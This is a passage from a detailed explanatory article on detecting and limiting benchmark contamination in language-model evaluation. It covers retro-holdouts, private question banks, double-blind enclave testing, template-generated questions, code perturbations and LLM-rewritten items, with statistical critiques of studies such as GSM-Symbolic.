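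High scores also leave less room for a gap. Suppose memorisation lets a model answer 40% of the items it would otherwise get wrong. A model that could solve 60% of the test without memorisation gains 16 points, while one that could solve 95% gains only 2. Both have memorised equally well, but the gap would be noticeable only for the weaker model.

A matched copy can also miss contamination because it is so similar to the original. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of the MuSR benchmark, its score rose about as much on the other half as on the half it had seen. That model would have scored almost the same on MuSR and a perfect copy of it, even though training on the test had raised its score by 20 points or more. So a small gap between well-matched sets doesn't rule out exposure, though a large gap is good evidence of it.

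Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first. They promised to publish it once three open models from different lineages reached 95%, or in June 2025 if that came sooner. The deadline has passed, so testers should assume that the problems are public and that any model trained since may have seen them.

### Retro-holdouts

A holdout is the part of a randomly split dataset that researchers keep for testing. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) define a retro-holdout as a matching test set written years after the original that passes four statistical tests of similarity to it. They made one for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because they believe a popular myth.

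They copied only the Misconceptions category, and only some of that. TruthfulQA's makers had built much of the test by keeping questions that a particular version of GPT-3 got wrong. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection. For the remaining questions, people wrote new ones without help from language models, and the copy passed all four tests:

| Test | Expected if the sets are alike | Result |
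|---|---|---|
| Difference in score for three models from before TruthfulQA | 0 points | 1.2 to 3.3 points |
| A small language model, BERT, sorts items into old and new | 50% correct | 53.7% |
| People pick the one new item out of three | 33.3% correct | 31.3% |
| A program compares the meanings of the items | Similarity within the range of chance | Within range |

Passing means only that the tests found no clear difference, and differences are harder to detect with fewer items. The margins on the three score differences ran from ±2.8 to ±8.0 points, so the copy could be several points harder without failing. Requiring a narrow margin as well would be better. For a model that gets half the items right, a margin of ±3 points takes about 2,100 items in each set. The old models are also much weaker than the ones under test, and two sets can be equally hard for a weak model but not for a strong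 one.

Haimes and colleagues tested 20 models and found gaps of up to 16 points, more than those margins can explain. GPT-3.5 lost 13.1 points, GPT-4 11.1 and Mistral 7B 8.5, and a difference in difficulty might explain much of these three gaps. An earlier study by Deng and colleagues asked models to fill in a missing wrong answer from a TruthfulQA item. Mistral 7B gave the exact words most often (15%), then GPT-4 (12%) and GPT-3.5 (10%), the reverse of their order by gap. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but GSM1k's weak correlation also suggests that word-for-word recall is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated.

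Parts of this copy went online in January 2024, so it works only for models with an earlier training cutoff. Haimes and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers keep some items private from the start and regularly compare scores on the public and private items. If the split is random, the two sets differ only by chance, so benchmark makers don't have to show later that they match.

### Private question banks

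The industry group MLCommons says in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that its safety benchmark, AILuminate, has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test in each language.

LLMEval-Fair keeps all 220,000 of its graduate-level questions private and draws an unseen sample for every run. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used it to track nearly 60 models over 30 months. They report that scores on memorised knowledge reached a ceiling, that the method exposed contamination static benchmarks cannot detect, and that the ranking of the models stayed stable.

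The size of the bank limits the damage from any one leak. If each run used 1,000 questions, 60 runs would use up 60,000, or about 27% of the bank. But fresh samples add some noise to the scores. Two models that can each solve 80% of the bank may easily score 3 points apart if they get different samples of 1,000. A language model marks the answers, and it agrees with human experts 90% of the time. The disagreements would do little harm if they affected all models equally, but they could change the ranking if the marker gave higher marks to one model's style.

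A tester still has to give the private questions to the model. For open models, the tester can download the weights (the model's internal numbers) and run the test in private. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep their weights secret, so the tester has to send the questions to the company's servers. GSM1k's makers had to do this too. They assumed that companies do not usually train on such data, and kept a few extra problems in reserve in case they were wrong.

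### Double-blind evaluation

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which the company could not see the questions and the testers could not see the model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that until then one side always had to take a risk, because either the evaluators handed over their prompts or the company handed over its weights.

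The pilot used a secure enclave, a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. The processor contains a secret key from the factory. It uses the key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and anyone can check that the signature comes from a genuine chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure in seven steps:

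1. The company prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the scoring code.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off later but gets no other special access.
3. Both sides request the signed fingerprint and check that the enclave is running the software they expect.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to work with.
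5. Both sides upload their real material in encrypted form.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. The owner can black out secret parts, and a program checks that those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
7. When both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they have agreed should get it.

AVERI, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it on its own prompts, written to elicit harmful content relevant to Singapore. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, adds that Google could not see the model's responses either, which matters because a response often reveals the prompt.

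| | Google DeepMind can see it | The evaluator can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Test prompts | No | Yes |
| Model's responses | No | Yes |

A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset). The new pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides, but its protection had gaps, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini depends on Google's own software functions, and replacing them all with public ones would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code, as step 6 requires, but accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also cannot rebuild an exact copy of the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and a Google service signs and verifies the report containing that fingerprint.

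An enclave is meant to be safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not work together against the user. In the pilot, the cloud provider was Google, which was also the company that was not supposed to see the prompts. The evaluators were much better protected than if they had sent Google the prompts in the ordinary way, but they still had to trust it to some extent. They also could not inspect the weights to confirm that the model was the one Google's customers use. Comparing its answers to some harmless prompts with those of the public version would be a useful check.

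Trask and colleagues publish no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure but not about Gemini's performance. The encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. Flash-Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, but the largest models need many, so the next step is to extend the method to linked groups of chips.

Even when the prompts are hidden, a developer can enter many versions of a model and announce only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues in which one company had tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Suppose 27 equally good models each get about 80% on a private test of 1,000 items. If their random errors are independent, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, even though the questions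 stayed secret. Evaluators can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or publishing every result.

### Unpublished physics problems

A test needs much less protection if it only has to stay secret until the models have taken it. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists supplied 50 research problems whose answers, as far as the team knew, nobody had published. Some problems came from the physicists' notes. More often, the physicists changed a problem from one of their recent papers, for example by moving a calculation from five-dimensional spacetime to four. The new answer cannot be guessed from the old one, so the solver has to find the method, understand it and redo the calculation. An expert in the area would typically need about a day or less to solve a problem.

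OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access and 46 without. With so few problems, 49 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. Most other models also did almost as well without the web. Chandra and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Using that memory is legitimate here, because physicists rely on published formulas too. The results show that the models can adapt known methods to new cases, but the problems did not require them to invent new methods.

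Some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out a leak. One solution appeared in the literature after the tests, and the paper now includes all 50 problems, so TheoPhysEval is an ordinary public benchmark for models trained from now on.

After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the answer key accepts the different choices the models made. Chandra and colleagues warn that other ambiguities may have gone undetected. In a test of 50 problems, each error in the answer key lowers a perfect model's score by 2 percentage points.

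### The cost of secrecy

Faulty items are hard to find if only the test's makers can read them. About a third of GSM1k's draft items had been dropped by the end of the independent solution stage, and outsiders have to trust that the makers of a private test were equally strict. If a model scores 94% on a private test, outsiders can't tell whether the model or the answer key was wrong on the other 6%. The problem gets worse as models improve, because faulty items then make up a larger share of those marked wrong.

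Outside experts have found many such faults when they could see the items. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified relied on engineers reading the bug reports and tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and concluded that some were broken and that the best models had nearly saturated the tests. Private tests also become too easy as models improve, so secrecy does not prevent saturation.

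The makers of a private test can still allow some outside checks. GSM1k's makers published 50 sample problems with their first results. Makers can also let independent experts read the whole test under a confidentiality agreement, though everyone else then has to trust those experts. If makers publish old items after replacing them, anyone can look for errors, but only after people have used the scores. Errors in the old items are a fair guide to errors in the current test only if the makers did not choose the best items to publish.

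## Generating questions from templates and programs

People wrote and reviewed GSM1k's 1,205 problems by hand, and the problems lose their value once they leak. A program can produce thousands of new questions in seconds if somebody first specifies how the question may vary and how to compute its answer. The program computes each answer from the values it puts into the question, so nobody has to solve the questions one by one.

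### An arithmetic template

A template is a question with blanks, together with a rule that computes the answer. For example, a template might read, "{name} picks {x} apples, gives {fraction} of them to a neighbour and then picks {y} more. How many apples does {name} have now?"

| Part of the template | Content |
|---|---|
| name | Any first name from a list |
| x | A whole number from 21 to 80 |
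| fraction | "half" (d = 2) or "a third" (d = 3) |
| y | A whole number from 5 to 16 |
| Condition | x is divisible by d |
| Answer rule | x − x/d + y |

The program picks values at random, fills in the blanks and applies the rule. For example, Omar, 42, a third and 9 give the answer 42 − 14 + 9 = 37. If the program picks 50 and a third, the neighbour would get 16⅔ apples, so it discards those values and tries again. There are 60 × 2 × 12 = 1,440 ways to choose the numbers. The range from 21 to 80 contains 30 even numbers and 20 multiples of 3, so (30 + 20) × 12 = 600 of these combinations give the neighbour a whole number of apples.

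A mistake in the answer rule makes every variant wrong, so a template needs more checking than a single question. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates. A program checked that each template gave the original answer when filled with the original numbers. The researchers also read ten variants of every template, and later re-examined any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

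Conditions rule out many combinations of numbers, so a template may have to allow a wider range to produce enough variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues widened the range for this reason, and it later became a point of dispute.

### Random graphs

All variants of the apple question need the same steps. DyVal, a method by Zhu and colleagues, also varies the steps. Chen and colleagues explain in their survey that DyVal starts from a random directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows, where following the arrows never leads back to the same point. Some points have a given value, and each of the others combines the values of the points that lead to it. A program turns the graph into sentences and adds a question about the value of the last point.

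A small graph might produce this question: "a is 4. b is 7. c is 3. d is the sum of a and b. e is the product of d and c. What is e?" The answer is 33. If the three given values range from 1 to 10 and each of the two steps can be addition, subtraction or multiplication, this graph shape gives 10³ × 3² = 9,000 questions. The tester can make the questions harder by adding points and arrows.

Chen and colleagues list several benchmarks similar to DyVal. S3Eval generates random tables and database queries, and NPHardEval generates random maps for problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. All of them let the tester control difficulty precisely, but their questions are unlike most of what people ask a model. A high score on DyVal is good evidence that a model can follow a chain of calculations, but weaker evidence that it can find the right calculation in an ordinary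 story.

### Programs that look different and do the same thing

A test of programming can keep its old items and change the look of the code. Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, did this with five kinds of change. They required that a changed program M(p) give the same result as the original program p for every input x:

M(p)(x) = p(x)

The original answer therefore stays correct. One of the tests was CRUXEval, where a model must predict a short program's output. The table gives an example of each change, how similar the changed programs are to the originals, and DeepSeek V3's score on them. DeepSeek V3 scored 65.8% on the original programs. BLEU measures this similarity by counting shared sequences of words and symbols, and identical texts get 100.

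| Change | Before | After | Similarity | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered names | `length` | `var2` | 43 | 63.9% |
| Random names | `length` | `Rjm` | 41 | 63.0% |
| Constant written as a sum | `lst[i] = 5` | `lst[i] = 7 - 2` | 70 | 46.7% |
| Different loop | `for i in range(length)` | `while i < length` | 44 | 58.0% |
| Padded condition | `if i == 3` | `if i == 3 and (8 > 6 or 8 < 6)` | 56 | 63.1% |

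Changing the names altered the text most but lowered DeepSeek V3's score by only 2 to 3 points, which suggests that the model did not rely heavily on memorised text. Replacing 5 with 7 − 2 lowered the score by 19 points, even though it altered the text least, so most of that drop probably comes from the extra calculation.

Difficulty with arithmetic is a less convincing explanation on CodeNet, a set of programs that the models had to translate into another programming language. A model can copy 7 − 2 without calculating it, yet GPT-4o mini fell from 90.2% to 72.5%. Perhaps the models are worse at handling code that no person would write.

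Combining several changes also altered the ranking of some models. On the original CodeNet programs, the largest of three Qwen2.5-Coder models scored 92.7%, the middle one 86.3% and the smallest 84.1%. With padded conditions, rewritten constants and new names, the order reversed, and the largest scored 63.7% while the smallest scored 73.6%. Guan and colleagues suspect contamination, because CodeNet came out a month before Qwen's developers stopped collecting training data. But the original order returned when the combination used different loops instead of new names, so the ranking depends on which changes the tester chooses.

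Guan and colleagues obtained better evidence by contaminating a model on purpose. They trained a small version of Qwen2.5-Coder on CRUXEval for 20 rounds, which roughly tripled its score on the original items. The training made almost no difference to its score on a version of the benchmark with different loops, rewritten constants and random names. The changes had stopped the model from benefiting from memorised answers, at least in the case of this one small model.

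### Recombined textbook statements

Templates and graphs suit subjects with a rule for computing the answer. To test factual knowledge, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) generate questions by recombining statements in *Encyclo-K*. They took 21,525 true statements from 62 textbooks, in subjects from medicine to law, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 write 21,494 false ones that sound equally professional. A program puts 8 to 10 statements into each question and offers 4 to 8 options, each a combination of 2 to 4 of those statements. The model being tested has to pick the option whose statements are all true.

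OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored highest of more than 50 models, with 62.1% on 5,038 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 61.8%. To see whether the choice of questions matters, Liang and colleagues generated five different sets and tested three models on them. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 46.3% and 48.8%, Qwen3-32B between 36.3% and 38.3%, and Qwen2.5-32B between 23.4% and 26.6%. The three models ranked in the same order on every set, but they are about ten points apart, and two models as close as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro could easily swap places on a different set.

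A model that has learned which of the 43,019 statements are true can answer any question made from them, even if, as Liang and colleagues argue, there are too many combinations to memorise. The 1,620 law statements alone give about 2 × 10²³ different groups of nine. Each set of 5,038 questions uses about 45,000 statements, counting repeats. If the program picks them independently for each question, publishing one set reveals about 65% of the collection, so about 65% of the statements in the next set will already be public.

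The study also compared these questions with single statements that a model had to judge true or false. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 69.3% of the single statements and 49.0% of the combined questions. Liang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that considering several statements together is harder. However, a guess is right half the time on a true-or-false statement and only about 18% of the time on a combined question. After correcting for guessing, DeepSeek-R1 scores about 39% on the single statements and 38% on the combined questions. The same correction leaves a gap of about 10 points for Qwen3-32B, so combining statements seems to make the task harder for some models.

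### Six criteria for a dynamic benchmark

Chen and colleagues propose six criteria for judging dynamic benchmarks. In the formulas below, D is the original set of items, Dᵢ is the i-th generated set, and n(D) is the number of items in D. Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the questions and the answer key of Dᵢ. Each average is over all generated sets or all pairs of them.

| Criterion | Formula |
|---|---|
| Correctness | average of S(Yᵢ, G(Xᵢ)) |
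| Scalability | average of n(Dᵢ) / (n(D) × cost of generating Dᵢ) |
| Collision | average of n(Dᵢ ∩ Dⱼ) / n(D) |
| Stability of complexity | variance of Ψ(Dᵢ) |
| Diversity | average of Θ(Dᵢ, D), and average of Θ(Dᵢ, Dⱼ) |
| Interpretability | none |

**Correctness** is how closely the answer key agrees with the true answers. S measures this agreement, and G is a reliable source of true answers, such as an expert. If 2 of 100 templates have a faulty answer rule, correctness is 98% no matter how many variants the program generates.

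**Scalability** is the number of new items per original item and unit of cost. If 100 templates take 50 hours to write and produce 5,000 variants, scalability is 5,000 / (100 × 50), or 1 variant per template per hour. Producing 50,000 variants instead would raise it to 10 with almost no extra work. This increase overstates the benefit, because the additional variants repeat the same 100 problems and add little new evidence.

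**Collision** is the overlap between two generated sets. Two random sets of 50 from the 600 apple questions share 50 × 50 / 600 items on average, which is about 4, or 8% of a set. This ignores names, since a new name leaves the sum unchanged. Chen and colleagues also measure how many new sets it takes until every item of an existing set has appeared again, which is about 52 for the apple questions. Overlap becomes a problem much sooner, because after a tester has published eight sets, about half the items in the ninth will already be public.

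**Stability of complexity** requires a measure of difficulty, Ψ, such as the number of steps in a problem. A low variance in Ψ across the generated sets Dᵢ means that they are about equally hard, but they could all be harder than the original set D. A tester who wants to compare old and new scores therefore also has to compare Ψ(Dᵢ) with Ψ(D).

**Diversity** is how much the new items differ from the originals, and how much one generated set differs from another. It is measured by Θ, which can be any measure of difference, such as one based on BLEU. The DeepSeek V3 results show the weakness of measuring diversity by wording, since the smallest change to the text had the largest effect.

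**Interpretability** is how easily a person can understand how an item was generated. Every question from the apple template follows the same line of arithmetic, so a reviewer can check that rule instead of each question.

### The results of GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants of each of their 100 templates and arranged the resulting 5,000 questions in 50 sets, each with one variant of every template. They tested 25 models, with eight solved examples in the prompt. They also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses, and another version by adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the average score in percent for four of the models.

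| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

With new names and numbers, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on average than on the original questions. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a possible sign of contamination, because a model that has memorised a solution may repeat it with the wrong numbers.

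Scores also varied between the 50 sets. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. Gemma2-9B's gap is unsurprising given that its scores had a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest and lowest of 50 random values usually lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which would be about 13 points here.

The same standard deviation gives a rough idea of how consistent a model is. Given two random variants of the same question, Gemma2-9B will solve one and fail the other about 18% of the time, and GPT-4o about 7% of the time. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that someone who really understood a question would solve all its variants, apart from rare slips.

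In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which changes the answer to $24. A second added clause gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which changes it to $18. Smaller models did much worse on questions with added clauses, while o1-preview's scores hardly changed. Many people would also do much worse on these questions, so the drop alone does not point to memorisation.

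The irrelevant clauses had the largest effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another question, Liam buys school supplies whose prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off today's prices, although the question was what Liam should pay now. Several of the models did no better when given eight solved variants of the same question without the extra clause.

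School problems rarely contain useless information, so a solver may assume that every number matters. Some of the clauses can also be read in more than one way. One question asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins", and the models left out the donated items. Errors on the kiwi question are harder to explain this way, because small kiwis still count toward the total. Scores from people on the same questions would show how much of the drop is due to wording, but the study has none.

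Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that current models cannot perform genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Their results for the best models are hard to reconcile with so general a claim. GPT-4o did equally well with new numbers, and o1-preview could handle two more clauses. But the tests with irrelevant clauses do show that even these models relied on habits that fit most school problems, rather than on the content of the particular question.

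### The statistical re-evaluation

The 100 original questions are a small sample, so a model's score on them depends partly on chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that comparing this score with the scores on new questions has to allow for chance in both. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops in score they reported are not statistically significant on that basis, but they disagree with the assumption that a reasoner's answers vary by chance.

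Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, then ran 20 of the 25 models again. They left out OpenAI's four models and one of Microsoft's. They analysed the answers with a mixed-effects model, a statistical method for data that comes in groups. The groups here are the templates. Fifty variants of one easy question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that solves one will probably solve most of the others. The analysis therefore gives each template its own level of difficulty:

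log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · V + uₜ

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term uₜ is high for easy templates and low for hard ones, and b is the effect of being a variant after allowing for the template's difficulty. The name "mixed" refers to combining an effect shared by all templates (b) with one that varies by template (uₜ).

For the model phi-2, b corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.23, so the odds of a correct answer on a variant are 0.23 times the odds on the original question. If phi-2 has a 50% chance of solving an original question, its chance on a variant is 0.23 / 1.23, or about 19%.

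Długosz and colleagues checked how far b could be due to chance by redoing the analysis 2,000 times for each model. Each time, they used 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. If the estimate of b keeps the same sign in nearly all the reruns, the result does not depend on a few unusual templates.

Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, all of them drops. In 20 tests at the usual 5% level, about one would be significant by chance. After a correction for this, only phi-2's drop was still significant.

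But the other drops may still be real. In the new run, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average change was −5.3 points. The models all answered the same questions, so their results are not independent, but they do suggest a common cause, which could be contamination or slightly harder variants.

Długosz and colleagues found one way in which they are harder. The numbers in the variants tend to be larger than those in the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. To allow for this, they gave each question a number load γ, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text. An apple question with 42 and 9 has γ = 1.62 + 0.95 = 2.57. They then added a term for γ to the formula:

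log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · V + c · γ + uₜ

With this term included, four of the eight drops were no longer significant, though they did not disappear. For gemma-2b, one of those four models, the odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, so the correction explains little of its drop. The odds ratio for Phi-3.5-mini moved much more, from 0.33 to 0.59.

Larger numbers can lower a model's score even if it rarely gets a single calculation wrong, because small error rates add up over a problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that larger numbers could hardly matter because such errors are so rare. Gemma2-9B-it got 98.9% of its calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. In a problem with four calculations, where any error spoils the answer, those rates would give scores of 95.7% and 93.4%, a drop of 2.3 points. The model's whole drop in the new run was 3.4 points.

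The clearest evidence on arithmetic comes from phi-2, the model with the largest drop. With the ordinary prompt, it scored 60.0% on the originals and 39.7% on the variants. When Długosz and colleagues asked it to write a short Python program to do the arithmetic, it scored 63.0% and 66.6%, so it could evidently work out which calculations to do. Two other models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, showed a significant drop only with the original prompt. Larger numbers did not explain these drops, which the researchers attribute to patterns learned in training.

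The new run also casts doubt on some of the original figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same score on the variants, 25.6%, for Gemma-7b and for its version trained to follow instructions, although the two scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. This looks like a copying error. The listed score gives Gemma-7b the largest drop in their main comparison, 24.4 points, but in the new run the model lost only 0.3 points. Other scores differed by up to 27 points between the two studies, perhaps because the developers had updated the models or the prompts differed slightly.

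The re-evaluation did not cover the longer questions or the irrelevant clauses. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered Phi-3.5-mini's score from 82% to 22%, a drop far too large to come from chance or slightly larger numbers. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is newer than 2024, so the results may not apply to today's leading models.

### Variants and newer models

More recent models have done about as well on simple variants as on the original tasks. *A2RBench* (2026), a generated test of abstract reasoning, has 108 original tasks and their variants, 1,054 tasks in total. GPT-5 scored 38.9% on the originals and 39.0% on the variants, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.8% and 41.0%. With only 108 originals, the margin of error is about 9 points, so these results rule out only a large drop. The original tasks were also new, so memorisation was unlikely to cause a gap.

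Replacing the symbols in a task lowered scores by 4.6 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 17.7 for GPT-5. The A2RBench paper interprets this as a sign that models depend on familiar symbols. If so, GPT-5 depended on them much more than Gemini 3 Pro did, even though their overall scores were only 2 points apart. An average over ordinary variants would not have revealed this difference.

### Training on the generator

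A developer who has the templates can generate training data from them. If the apple template produces 10,000 random questions, they will almost certainly include all 600 combinations of numbers, and a model could memorise the answers. A model cannot memorise every item from a larger generator, but it can still learn the few procedures that the generator uses. Chen and colleagues mention this risk for all public rule-based generators. The experiment by Guan and colleagues does not address it, because they trained their model on the original programs and not on changed ones.

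Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions generated from 50 templates with one added clause, which they kept separate from the test templates. The model's score rose slightly on test questions with one added clause but fell on those with two.

They conclude that more training data is unlikely to improve reasoning, but one experiment with one small model is weak evidence for that. They also suggest that better training data may partly explain o1-preview's higher scores, which sits uneasily with their conclusion. The large gains that Spiesberger and colleagues found on untouched MuSR items are further evidence against it. How much a model gains from training on similar items evidently depends on the model and the test.

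As with old contest problems, such practice need not count against a model. But if the model has learned only the generator's problems, its score is misleading as a measure of arithmetic in general.

Testers can check whether a model has practised on public templates by keeping other templates private and comparing its scores on the two sets. They can also test beyond the public generator's range, for example with larger graphs than any it produces. Fresh variants of public templates are not enough, because a model that has practised on a template will do well on all its variants.

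Such a comparison needs many templates. If a model is as inconsistent as Gemma2-9B was on GSM-Symbolic, the difference between its scores on 100 public and 100 private templates has a 95% margin of error of at least ±7.6 points, even with unlimited variants of each template. Four times as many templates would halve that margin.

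## Rewriting existing questions with a language model

Templates do not suit most questions on subjects such as history or law. A language model can reword almost any question, though, and this costs far less than commissioning new ones. The 448 graduate-level science questions of GPQA cost over $120,000 to produce, as Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*

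A typical pipeline has four steps:

1. The tester gives a language model an old item, with its options and answer.
2. The model rewords the item or writes a new question based on it.
3. A person or another model compares the new item with the old one, and repairs or discards it if something is wrong.
4. The items that pass make up the new test.

Human checking is slow and expensive, so many pipelines use a model for checking as well. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) describes several that use separate models to write and judge the items.

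### Keeping or changing the meaning

A rewrite that preserves a question's meaning changes only the wording, so the tester can keep the old answer key. A rewrite that changes the meaning produces a new question on the same or a related concept, and the model that writes it also has to supply the answer.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite questions using 16 strategies that preserve the meaning and four that change it. The table shows some of these strategies applied to a question from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The correct answer to the original question is that the Sun influences the formation of waves.

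| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | "Which statement best describes the effect of the Sun on the oceans?" |
| Synonyms | "Which statement best outlines the impact of the Sun on the oceans?" |
| Typing errors | "Which statemnt best descibes the efect of the Sun on the oceans?" |
| Reordered options | The correct option moves from A to B |
| Translation | The question and options are in Chinese or French |
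| New question in the same style | "Which statement best describes the role of the Moon on ocean tides?" |
| New question requiring analysis | How do the Sun's heat, ocean currents and temperature differences together affect the climate? |

The strategies in the last two rows change the question's meaning. Five of the meaning-preserving strategies combine several changes. The most thorough, called MPA, adds an introduction, replaces words, restructures the sentence, rewords the options, reorders them and adds a wrong one.

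### What average accuracy can hide

Researchers often judge a rewrite by whether scores fall. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) treats lower scores on reworded questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, as a sign of memorisation. But one of its two rewritten versions describes the subject of the question instead of naming it. The model then has to identify the subject before it can answer, so its score could fall even if it hadn't memorised the original questions. Tests of robustness such as *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which paraphrases about 54,000 questions, also depend on the assumption that rewording leaves the difficulty unchanged.

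*RePro* (2026) uses proofs to verify that each rewritten mathematics problem is valid and has the right answer, which rules out faulty rewrites as the reason for a drop in accuracy. Smaller models still lost accuracy. Qwen2-1.5B dropped by 21.1 points on the easiest problems and by 10.5 on those two levels up. Some other models improved, often because the rewriting had clarified the conditions or made a problem less dependent on its diagram. The size of the drop had almost no correlation with how much the wording or the numbers had changed, which is a little surprising if the models were relying on memorised wording.

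A drop in score is also hard to interpret without knowing what the model would score if it had never seen the test. Suppose a contaminated model falls from 90% to 75% after the rewrite. If it would have scored 75% without contamination, the rewrite may have removed the whole advantage, but if it would have scored 60%, half of the advantage remains.

Some researchers deliberately train a model on the original test, then check whether its score on the rewritten items matches its score before the training. This is a better check, but a fault in the rewrite that raises the score and another that lowers it can cancel out in the average.

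### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Sun and colleagues avoid this by comparing results item by item. Let D be the original test, D′ the rewritten test and n the number of items. M is a model that has not seen D, and M* is the same model after training on D. R(M, D) is the list of M's results on D, with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The two measures are:

fidelity = 1 − (number of items where R(M, D) and R(M, D′) differ) / n

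contamination resistance = 1 − (number of items where R(M, D′) and R(M*, D′) differ) / n

Fidelity is the share of items on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result before and after the rewrite. Contamination resistance is the share of rewritten items on which training on the originals makes no difference to the result. Here is an invented example with five items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Accuracy |
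|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original items | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Contaminated model, original items | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Clean model, rewritten items | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Contaminated model, rewritten items | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |

The rewrite lowers the contaminated model's score by 40 points, to exactly the clean model's score on the original questions, so it looks completely successful when judged by average accuracy.

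But the clean model's result changed on items 2 and 3, so fidelity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The rewrite may have made those items harder or their answer keys wrong. Training on the originals changed the result on rewritten items 4 and 5, so resistance is also 0.6. The contaminated model gained two items from memorised answers and lost two because of the rewrite, so its average looks right.

A rewriting method can easily do well on fidelity or resistance alone. Leaving a test unchanged gives a fidelity of 1, and replacing an arithmetic test with a history test would give high resistance.

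### The test of 20 strategies

To measure resistance, a researcher needs the same model with and without contamination. Sun and colleagues started with 14 open models and excluded four because at least one of three detection methods flagged them. The remaining ten had between 3 and 34 billion parameters.

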